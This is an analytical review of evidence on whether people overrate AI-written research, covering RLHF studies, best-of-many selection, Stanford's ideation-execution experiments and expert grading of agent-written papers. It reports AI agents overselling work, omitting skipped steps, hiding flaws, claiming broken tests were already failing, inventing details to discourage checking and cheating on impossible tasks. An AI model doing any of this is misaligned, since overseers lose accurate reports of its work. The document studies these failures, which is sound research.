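Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the reading result and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs could explain much of it. During training, the code cut off each story after about 480 tokens. When they had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the originals, it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story. With little chance of finding the right answer and no reward for doing so, the model could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

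They then fixed the version of the experiment that used general preferences. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

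In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defended their design by saying that popular training software often cuts long inputs and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source for every answer. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice, even though it presents the setup as standard practice.

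The repaired experiment shows that training on approval can make a model more accurate when the model can find the truth and the reward model can recognise it. But Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the study with people, so we don't know how convincing the 28% of answers that were still wrong would have been. Accuracy and false acceptance can rise together, as in the example where training corrects 50 obvious errors.

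The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off only about a third of the problems, and the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such issues explained most of the programming effect. The limit on program length may still have encouraged denser code that was harder to check.

Wen and colleagues' figures for the reading task therefore come from training in which the model mostly could not determine the correct answer and the reward model could not determine it at all. That is an odd way to train a model to answer questions about a story, but it is closer to training a model on research that nobody can check. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk. They say models in real products have already learned to mislead people, though from the feedback of ordinary users rather than paid raters.

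### Picking the best of a hundred drafts

Overrating can also grow without any training. Suppose a team has an AI write 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest rating. The drafts vary in quality and in how much reviewers overrate them. Let quality and overrating be independent, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Both are measured from their averages, so a typical draft has a quality, overrating and rating of 0. To leave out noise, assume a very large panel rates every draft.

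A draft's rating is then its quality plus its overrating. The variances of independent quantities add, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-rated draft has an expected rating of about 3.55. Quality and overrating vary equally, so each contributes half of that, or about 1.77 points.

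If overrating has a standard deviation of *s* instead of 1, the same reasoning gives:

*winner's expected rating = 2.51 × √(1 + s²)*

*winner's expected quality = 2.51 ÷ √(1 + s²)*

| Standard deviation of overrating | Winner's rating | Winner's quality | Winner's overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing on quality alone) | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

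As overrating varies more from draft to draft, the highest-rated draft receives a higher rating, but its actual quality falls. It is still better than a typical draft in every row, so choosing by rating is better than choosing at random. But reviewers overrate it even though they rate the typical draft accurately. A laboratory could check a random sample of its AI's drafts, find that the ratings were right on average, and still overrate every draft it chose to publish.

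Generating more drafts increases both the quality of the top-rated draft and how much it is overrated. If quality and rating error each have a standard deviation of 1 point across drafts, the top-rated draft's expected overrating is 1.09 points with 10 drafts, 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000.

People choose among their own drafts too, but a person who needs weeks to write a paper has few to choose from. Suppose a team compares a researcher's only draft with the highest-rated of 100 AI drafts, all drawn from the same distribution. The AI's paper would score 3.55 points higher on average but be only 1.77 points better. The AI may deserve credit for producing so many drafts, but the ratings would show twice its real advantage.

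The exact figures depend on assuming bell curves. Real rating scales have a maximum, and reviewers may look harder at a result that seems too good, both of which could limit overrating. But if extreme overrating is more common than it would be under a bell curve, the top-rated draft from a very large set would usually be one that reviewers had badly overrated.

RLHF repeats this kind of selection many times and changes the model along the way, so reviewers can overrate even a single draft that nobody selected.

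### Overselling in practice

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes similar problems in daily work with AI agents. Greenblatt found that the agents often oversold their work, left out problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts and did not mention this in its report.

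In another case, AI agents wrote questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and did not mention the flaw. It named the problem at once when he asked whether there were any issues. He says he has not seen Anthropic's models tell direct, obviously intentional lies. By his account, they usually admit to unfinished work if he asks, but a reviewer who reads only the finished report can't ask.

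Greenblatt also had separate AI systems review the work. They were often useful, but some accepted reports of results that the agents had not achieved, occasionally even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. He found that a reviewer's assessment could be surprisingly weakly related to real progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better despite achieving less. Human experts might have done better than these AI reviewers, but Greenblatt describes often thinking that a project was going well and realising later that the AI had been much less useful than it seemed.

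If weaker work tends to be overrated more, choosing by rating is less useful than the table suggests. Suppose overrating has a standard deviation of 2, as in the table's last row, but also has a correlation of −0.5 with quality. The covariance between quality and rating is then 1 + (−0.5 × 1 × 2) = 0, so the best-rated of 100 drafts would have an expected rating of about 4.3 but would be no better, on average, than a draft picked at random. With a stronger negative correlation, it would be worse than a random draft.

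Greenblatt suspects the main cause is training that grades hard-to-check tasks badly. He doesn't think the models have a coherent plan to deceive. Extra instructions and reviews he designed for specific problems solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. He also noticed that the final reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project when the agents had already used their own reviews to decide what to work on. Selection would have this effect, because the agents had by then fixed the faults their own reviews caught, and the remaining faults were harder for a similar reviewer to find.

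All of this is one researcher's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt often gives AI agents very hard tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods, and he expects that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming see fewer of these problems. He can't always tell whether a failure comes from bad incentives or a lack of ability. But his account matches some other users' complaints. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one programmer reports that several times a week Opus 4.6 breaks something and then claims the test was already failing.

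### Forecasts and replies

Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost completely eliminated. Both forecasts are for tasks as difficult for future models as his tasks were for the models of April 2026. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist in work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree, automatic tests don't help, and checking may be nearly as hard as doing the work.

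The most detailed reply in the discussion comes from a commenter others call Sam, who is "probably one of the lab employees" Greenblatt was arguing against. Sam accepted the description and came to think that such behaviour was more common than they had believed. In a later edit, they added that they had probably underestimated its importance too. Sam mainly objects to what the behaviour is taken to imply. They think it comes from learned habits rather than strategy, so it is easier to detect and less dangerous than the kinds of misalignment many people had expected from models this capable. Sam's position is still close to Greenblatt's when it comes to rating research, since Sam also worries that developers will fail to make AI good at tasks that are hard to evaluate, such as alignment research.

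Another commenter reported that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the essay, was less likely to leave a task unfinished. They had also heard from a company that builds training tasks for Anthropic that Anthropic had already issued new rules against some of these behaviours. These reports are anecdotal, but they are consistent with Greenblatt's view that the easily noticed problems will disappear first.

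### Measurements on later models

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, and recent ones suggest progress on honesty. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, deception-related behaviours fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6. A companion page, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives results for MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they believe to be false. Mythos Preview stayed honest in 95.4% of cases, compared with 90.3% for Opus 4.6.

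MASK doesn't measure overselling, because a report can omit a failed experiment without making any false statements. Greenblatt was sceptical of the card's favourable picture for other reasons. He had found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than he would have expected from their cards. He also pointed out that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a rate similar to earlier models'.

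A participant in the LessWrong discussion quotes a more worrying example from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had never started one part of a job. When the user asked why that part was taking so long, the model made up technical details and discouraged the user from checking. Sam replied that the examples in that part of the card came from various versions of the model, not necessarily the final one.

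The most relevant figure is for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Assessing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a summary of a video about the model's system card, says the model misreported its results 0% of the time. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a LessWrong review of the same card, also describes honesty as considerably improved. The 0% figure is second-hand, and even a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional misreporting. If a model misreported nothing in 100 test runs, for example, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

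A test of misreporting also works only if the testers know what happened. They can check a claim that the code passed against the test results, but they have no such record of whether an argument about the behaviour of future AI systems is sound. A score of 0% is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.8 is more honest about work that people can check, but much weaker evidence about its honesty on the very-hard-to-check work that Greenblatt excluded from his forecasts.

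Other developers' statements are broader and harder to apply to research reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The card also includes a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, which could help a model aim directly for approval.

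Selection can also inflate honesty scores. Greenblatt argues that AI companies keep improving their models on the limited measures of alignment they have, and that these gains may not carry over to other tasks. A company that tries many versions of its training and keeps the model with the best honesty score has the same problem as the team with 100 drafts, and that model will probably be less honest than its score suggests.

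## AI research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

Reviewers have to guess whether a proposed research idea will work until somebody carries it out and they can see the results. The ideation-execution gap is the change in an idea's expert rating between the written proposal and the completed project. If the later rating is more accurate, the gap roughly measures how much reviewers overrated the proposal. Researchers at Stanford University measured this gap for AI and human ideas in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language models.

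### Where the ideas came from

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers, most of them PhD students, to write one proposal each. All the proposals were about prompting, meaning better ways to word or sequence the instructions given to a language model. Writers chose from seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving the code that models write. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300 and could win another $1,000 if reviewers put their idea in the top five. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and the average writer placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the human proposals were ordinary work rather than anyone's best.

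The AI proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, the system searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, and filtered out those too similar to earlier ones, leaving about 200. It expanded these into full proposals and compared them in pairs over five rounds, giving a point to the better proposal each time. To check this ranking method, Si and colleagues gave Claude pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

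One AI set consisted of the top-ranked proposals. Chenglei Si, the first author, chose the best AI proposals himself for another set, and 17 of his 49 choices were also in the first. Si had expected the AI ideas to do better than the human ones, while his two co-authors expected no difference.

### Equal prose, unequal length

The human writers and the AI worked from the same template and example. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, instructed to change only wording and formatting, and Si checked that the human proposals kept their content. In a small test, expert judges who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

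Smoother grammar or a tidier layout therefore can't explain much of any AI advantage, but the rewriting left other presentation cues in place. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and the earlier experiments on length suggest that readers trust longer explanations more. The AI proposals also kept their impressive names. Reviewers gave one, called "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", an average of 6.7 out of 10. A human proposal on the same topic, plainly titled "Translation with LLMs through Prompting with Long-Form Context", scored 4. Nobody tested whether the names affected the scores, and one pair of proposals can't show that they did.

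The titles of AI proposals do have a recognisable style. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, generated new proposals with the Stanford code and trained a simple program to tell their titles from those of human papers, which it did with 94.2% accuracy. Some reviewers may therefore have recognised AI proposals by their titles, even though the judges in the small test could not.

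### What reviewers thought of the proposals

In the 2024 study, 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. They wrote 298 reviews, two to four per proposal, and each review took an average of 32 minutes. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| | Human | AI, chosen by Claude | AI, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
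| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated both AI sets as significantly more novel than the human proposals. This held whether Si and colleagues counted each review separately, averaged the reviews of each idea, or compared each reviewer's scores for AI and human proposals. The ideas that Claude chose had no other advantage as consistent. Their lead in excitement was no longer significant when the reviews of each idea were averaged (p = 0.08), and they never scored significantly higher overall than the human ideas.

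In their comments on the AI proposals, reviewers complained about vague steps, unsuitable datasets, missing comparisons with existing methods and unrealistic assumptions. But their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), and only weakly with feasibility (0.10). A proposal that seemed new and exciting could score well even if reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out.

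Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and used one half to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with this sorting 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For finished papers at NeurIPS in 2021, the figure was 66%.

### Carrying out 43 of them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then paid 43 researchers to carry out a sample of the ideas. Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a randomly assigned idea from one of them, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. Human ideas went to 19 researchers and AI ideas to 24. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method.

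The projects took an average of 103 hours each. Another panel of 58 researchers then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. At the study's rates of pay, the work and the reviews cost over $120,000, excluding computing, which helps explain why most evaluations stop at the proposal. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had tried using an AI agent to carry out the ideas, but it often skipped or altered steps in the methods it was supposed to compare, which made its results misleading.

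The next table gives the average scores for the 43 ideas before and after they were carried out. Each idea counts once, and the p-values test whether scores fell more for AI ideas than for human ones.

| | Human ideas | Change | AI ideas | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 0.001 |
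| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 0.004 |

On the form for finished projects, an effectiveness score of 6 meant noticeable improvements over existing methods in some tests, 5 meant mixed results, and 3 meant the method was mostly no better than existing ones. On this scale, reviewers of the proposals expected the average AI idea to bring noticeable improvements, but reviewers of the finished projects rated it about halfway between mixed and mostly no better than existing methods. Both groups rated the average human idea close to mixed.

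The overall score also fell for human ideas, which suggests that reviewers held finished papers to a higher standard than proposals. Comparing the drop for AI ideas with the drop for human ideas removes the effect of anything that lowered both equally. If the later effectiveness ratings were accurate and the participants gave every idea a fair trial, reviewers had overrated the effectiveness of the AI proposals by an average of 1.88 points and that of the human proposals by 0.05.

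It is less clear whether the human ideas ended up better. They scored higher than the AI ideas on all four measures after execution, but none of these differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once (p-values range from 0.18 to 0.59). For effectiveness, the p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from an AI lead of about 0.4 points to a human lead of about 1.7 points.

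When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, human ideas score significantly higher than AI ideas on excitement, effectiveness, technical soundness and overall score (p = 0.01 for each), but not on novelty (p = 0.21). However, four reviews of the same weak project aren't four independent pieces of evidence about AI ideas in general. This analysis also used one-sided tests, which check only whether AI ideas score lower and so reach significance more easily. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their mixed evidence does not confirm their preregistered hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently after execution.

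### Why the AI ideas lost more

Reviewers of the proposals had no results, and some wrote that they were assuming the experiments would succeed. One thought an AI idea called "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments went well, but added that the method might not work at all. Reviewers also had to guess whether the human ideas would work, so this explains the larger drop in the AI ideas' ratings only if those ratings depended more on the guess. That is plausible, because the human ideas tended to be more cautious. One reviewer in the 2024 study said a proposal would not be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work".

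Part of the fall in scores may not reflect a mistake, because a reviewer asked how exciting a proposal is might reasonably rate how exciting it would be if it worked. This excuse is weaker for the effectiveness scores, since an estimate of how well a method will do should already allow for the chance that it fails.

The lower novelty scores are harder to explain, because a failed experiment doesn't make a method less original. Reviewers may have let disappointing results lower their opinion of the whole project, much as the crowdworkers in an earlier experiment marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong. Consistent with this, ideas whose overall score fell also tended to lose novelty points (a correlation of 0.81). Reviewers may also have noticed similar earlier work once they saw the method in detail. They could count papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, which might have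 made every idea seem less new, but the human ideas kept their novelty scores.

Reviewers had also given some AI proposals credit for plans that were too expensive to carry out. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and one reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The participant who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human ratings. Participants replaced human evaluations in this way in six of the 24 AI projects and in none of the human ones. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six projects, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell slightly more, by 1.92 points, and their scores on all four measures still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

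The other changes that participants made show that a detailed plan can still be wrong.

| Changes to the plan | 19 human ideas | 24 AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 11 | 18 |
| Measures of success | 5 | 13 |
| Prompt details | 13 | 7 |

Human proposals more often left out the exact prompts, so participants had to write them. AI proposals more often needed different datasets or measures of success. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, so the participant had to drop it. A reviewer with half an hour might well prefer a plan that names its datasets to one that leaves gaps, without checking whether the datasets are suitable. Still, the changes participants made can't easily explain why the ratings of AI ideas fell further, because they generally improved the experiments.

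Reviewers also found more to criticise in finished projects. One found that the method "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was not markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Another complained that a project had compared its method only with the simplest alternatives. Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments into ten categories and found that comments about results and experimental rigour were much more common after execution. They write that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked problems such as missing comparisons. But such problems were among the common complaints about AI proposals in the 2024 study, so some reviewers did notice them. Those reviewers may not have known how much to deduct for a fault whose consequences they couldn't see.

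### Chance, selection and the people who did the work

A high first score is often partly due to luck, so a second score tends to be closer to the average even if nothing has changed. This is called regression to the mean. Random assignment should have prevented most of it, because nobody chose ideas for execution based on their high ratings. But the 24 AI ideas started well above the average for AI ideas, with a first effectiveness score of 6.00 compared with about 5.5 in both full AI sets. The 19 human ideas started slightly low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10. These differences are larger than a random draw would usually produce, and the 23 participants who dropped out may have contributed to them.

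One way to correct for this is to replace the first scores of the 43 ideas with the average first scores of all the proposals. The table shows how much more the scores fell for AI ideas than for human ideas. The last column gives a range because there were two sets of AI ideas.

| | As reported | With the averages of all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0.93 to 1.09 |
| Excitement | 1.84 | 1.21 to 1.48 |
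| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 1.04 to 1.13 |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.70 to 1.19 |

With this correction, the AI ideas' ratings still fall further on every measure, but luck could account for around 40% of the reported difference in effectiveness. By a rough calculation, the difference in excitement would remain clearly significant, while the difference in effectiveness would become borderline. The correction is too large if the 24 AI ideas really were better than the rest.

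Selection is another possible cause. Claude and Si each picked between 4 and 11 AI ideas per topic from a pool of about 200, while most people submitted an idea they had thought of on the spot. If the judge and the later reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, choosing the most impressive proposals also selects for overrated ones. Claude's ranking had been tested on how well it predicted which papers reviewers accept, so it may well have shared some of their mistakes. People who choose among many ideas of their own might show a similar gap. Teams that use AI to produce research ideas would still face the gap, because such systems are meant to generate many ideas and keep the best.

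The people who carried out the projects could also have made a difference. Those with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for the other group. But they reported knowing the topic slightly better (3.4 against 2.9 out of 5), and they had published a median of 11 papers rather than 5. Reviewers gave the two groups' code the same average score and judged that both had followed the original ideas about equally closely. The shorter hours could be a result of weaker ideas, if poor first results left participants with less to pursue. With so few projects, though, a handful of unusually good or careless participants could shift the averages.

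*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which represents research projects as graphs of linked questions, results and insights, uses this study as one of its examples. It rules out changes by the participants as the cause and attributes the gap to "the ideas and the judge". This explanation fits most of the evidence, but it rests on the same 43 projects, so it isn't independent confirmation.

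### Early ratings barely predicted later ones

Even if reviewers overrated AI proposals as a group, they might still have told the better ones from the worse ones. Si and colleagues tested this by correlating each idea's rating before it was carried out with its rating afterwards.

| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
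| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they had no linear relationship. To be statistically significant, a correlation must be beyond about 0.40 in either direction for the 24 AI ideas and about 0.46 for the 19 human ideas. Of these correlations, only the −0.32 for excitement comes close, and it is still too small to show that the most exciting AI ideas do worse.

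Noise alone could keep these correlations low. Suppose that only 30% of the variation in average ratings at each stage reflects real differences between ideas, and the rest comes from which reviewers happened to read them. Even if the two panels agreed perfectly about the underlying quality, the expected correlation would be only √(0.3 × 0.3), or 0.3. The results suggest that two to four reviews per proposal are of little use for choosing which ones to carry out, whether the ideas come from humans or AI, but they don't prove that experts are unable to pick promising proposals.

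Si and colleagues say that comparing each idea with itself removes the differences in quality between ideas and so makes the statistics clearer. This works when an idea's two ratings tend to go together, but here the correlations are low, so subtracting one rating from the other adds noise. The AI ideas' ratings fell more than the human ideas' ratings, and this difference is significant mainly because it adds the AI ideas' large lead before they were carried out to their small deficit afterwards. On effectiveness, for example, a lead of 1.17 points and a deficit of 0.66 give the reported difference of 1.83. The evidence that experts rated the AI proposals higher is therefore stronger than the evidence that those ideas were actually worse.

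### What kind of research this was

The studies covered only prompting research, where a participant can test an idea in three months with little computing power. Si and colleagues also left out survey, analysis and position papers because evaluating them tends to be very subjective. Evaluating conceptual alignment research tends to be subjective too, and often no decisive experiment can later correct a proposal's first rating.

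Six of the 43 projects were categorized as safety, which here meant making models harder to attack, or more secure and private. Four of these ideas came from AI and two from humans. After execution, a human proposal to make a model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge scored 5.3 overall, and an AI proposal to have a model imagine attacks before answering scored 4.8. Six projects are far too few for a separate comparison, and none of these topics resembles the question of whether a powerful system has hidden goals.

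The AI ideas all came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in June 2024, which is several generations old. Newer models may narrow the gap by proposing ideas that work more often, but they may also widen it by writing more convincing proposals for ideas that don't work. The 2024 results can't show which effect is larger.

### Old methods under new names

Reviewers can also overrate a proposal's novelty because they don't recognise where the method came from. Gupta and Pruthi tested this by asking 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents contained borrowed work and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals made with the Stanford system, the four AI proposals the Stanford team had published as examples, and ten complete papers by another system, The AI Scientist.

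The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a step-by-step match with one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. For every document with a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies. Those authors confirmed borrowing in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The share is 36% if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors.

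Two of the four Stanford examples were among the confirmed cases. One was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal for estimating how confident a language model should be in its answers. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper almost step by step but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper confirmed the match. The reviewers in the 2024 study had missed the match and given the proposal an average overall score of 6.

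Those reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to explain why a method wasn't new. But they had many other questions to answer in half an hour, whereas the experts in the later study knew what they were looking for. New terminology also makes a source harder to find.

Automatic checks also had difficulty detecting copied ideas. The Stanford system's search for similar papers removed only about 1% of its proposals. To test such tools, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When a language model was given a disguised proposal and its source together, it identified the copy about 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source through an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an AI search tool for papers, each failed on all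 36 proposals tested. An expert who has never read the original would also have to find it, which is much harder than recognising a copy when shown both.

The experts examined no human proposals, so these results don't show that AI borrows more than people do. Telling people to presume plagiarism can also make them see it where there is little. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered the experts' scores by two or more points in four cases, though the confirmed figure already reflects those changes. With only 50 documents, the true rate for similar AI work could be from about 14% to 37%, even if every confirmed case is correct. Gupta and Pruthi think their figure is more likely to be too low, because a thorough search takes more time than their participants had.

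Novelty scores might have fallen after execution partly because reviewers of the finished papers recognised borrowed methods that earlier reviewers had missed. Nobody has checked this for the 24 AI projects. A borrowed technique with a new name may still work well, but a team that counts it as a new result will overestimate the AI's contribution.

### Many proposals of one kind

Reviewers who rate proposals one at a time also can't see how similar an AI's ideas are to each other. About 95% of the 4,000 ideas Claude wrote on each topic were near-duplicates of others. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of AI proposals were more tightly clustered than those of human papers on the same topics, with an average spread about three quarters as large. Titles are only a rough guide to content, but the system had already removed the most obvious duplicates before this comparison.

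*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of ideas that models propose with the range found in published papers. According to a summary on the website HyperAI, the human ideas came from three large machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. The models' ideas concentrated heavily on bridging gaps between existing lines of work and combining known results, while the human ideas took a much wider variety of approaches.

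The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because years of work and peer review have already filtered out many weaker or more conventional ideas before papers are published. It also doesn't measure whether the ideas are good, and a field can make much progress by combining known results. But it suggests another way high novelty ratings could mislead. A proposal to combine two methods may look original to a reviewer who sees only that one. If the model makes the same kind of proposal on almost every topic, a team that collects a hundred of them will have less variety than the individual novelty scores would suggest.

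## Expert verdicts on finished AI-written papers

A finished paper contains results, which a proposal can't, and reviewers may also get the code and data. This gives them a chance to correct an early rating that was too high, as the second panel in the Stanford study seems to have done. But a paper also has more prose and technical detail that can impress reviewers, and if an AI wrote it, the AI chose which results to show. Whether experts overrate AI-written papers seems to depend on how well they know the exact question and how long they spend checking the answer.

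### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, had it write its own paper, and asked the original authors to grade the result as if for a top conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer because it hadn't been published, and the graders knew the question about as well as anyone could, having already spent months on it.

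Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, led from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other, from a group including Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a model becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

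The graders rejected both papers, although the agents handled the engineering well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had $3,000 of model credit, separate computing power for experiments, full internet access and six days, including a one-day extension.

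| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The main problem was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". He knew from his own work that the tested signals don't help, so he accepted that finding but rejected the general claim. He also recognised the agent's recommended alarm as a version of earlier methods. The alarm beat two published competing methods on artificial data, but the agent did not test those methods on real data. The alarm's own accuracy score fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is equivalent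 to guessing.

David Africa, who graded the personas paper, objected that the agent had picked its five personality traits without a good reason and that its results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The agent had also measured traits mainly by counting words typical of each one. If a model trains on cheerful text and then uses more cheerful words, the count may exaggerate how much its personality has changed.

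The literature reviews impressed both graders, who also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents then dropped those hypotheses after small, weak experiments and settled for less interesting ones. Both agents stopped before spending half of their model credit.

To check whether the model or agent software explained the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no novel contribution. The run supports Kirgis and colleagues' account of why agents fail, but they report no grades for it from the original authors, so it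 adds no third expert rating.

### Rejected, but not polished

These results are evidence against the idea that AI produces smooth, confident papers that fool experts. The agents' first versions were so hard to read that Kirgis and colleagues asked for a clearer rewrite, and the graders still gave the rewritten papers low marks for clarity. Nguyen could not tell which details mattered, and Africa found the prose "dense and heavily hedged". Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, which alone would have led the conference to reject them without review.

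The hedging seems to have come partly from feedback. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, as they needed to. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented results, and Nguyen praised his paper's honesty. This contrasts sharply with the overselling that Greenblatt described, although the agents here had instructions to double-check work they delegated.

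The experts therefore never graded a paper that was wrong but well written, the kind that would be expected to mislead them. The experiment is good evidence that AI agents did not reliably write persuasive papers on open-ended questions, at least with the models and software of mid-2026. It is weaker evidence of how the same graders would have judged the same weak conclusions if an agent had stated them clearly and confidently.

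Rejecting these papers may not have required months of expertise. The AI reviewer made many of the same criticisms as the human graders, including that six failed signals don't prove all internal signals are useless. The agents had described their methods and limitations openly enough for a reader to spot the gap. But Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised weak work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers deserved rejection.

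Two papers are also a small sample. The ICLR conference accepted 32% of submissions in 2025, so it would have rejected both of two randomly chosen papers 46% of the time. The two rejections are weak evidence by themselves. The low scores and specific objections are more informative, because a typical rejected paper is not a "strong reject" with a central claim that its experiments can't support.

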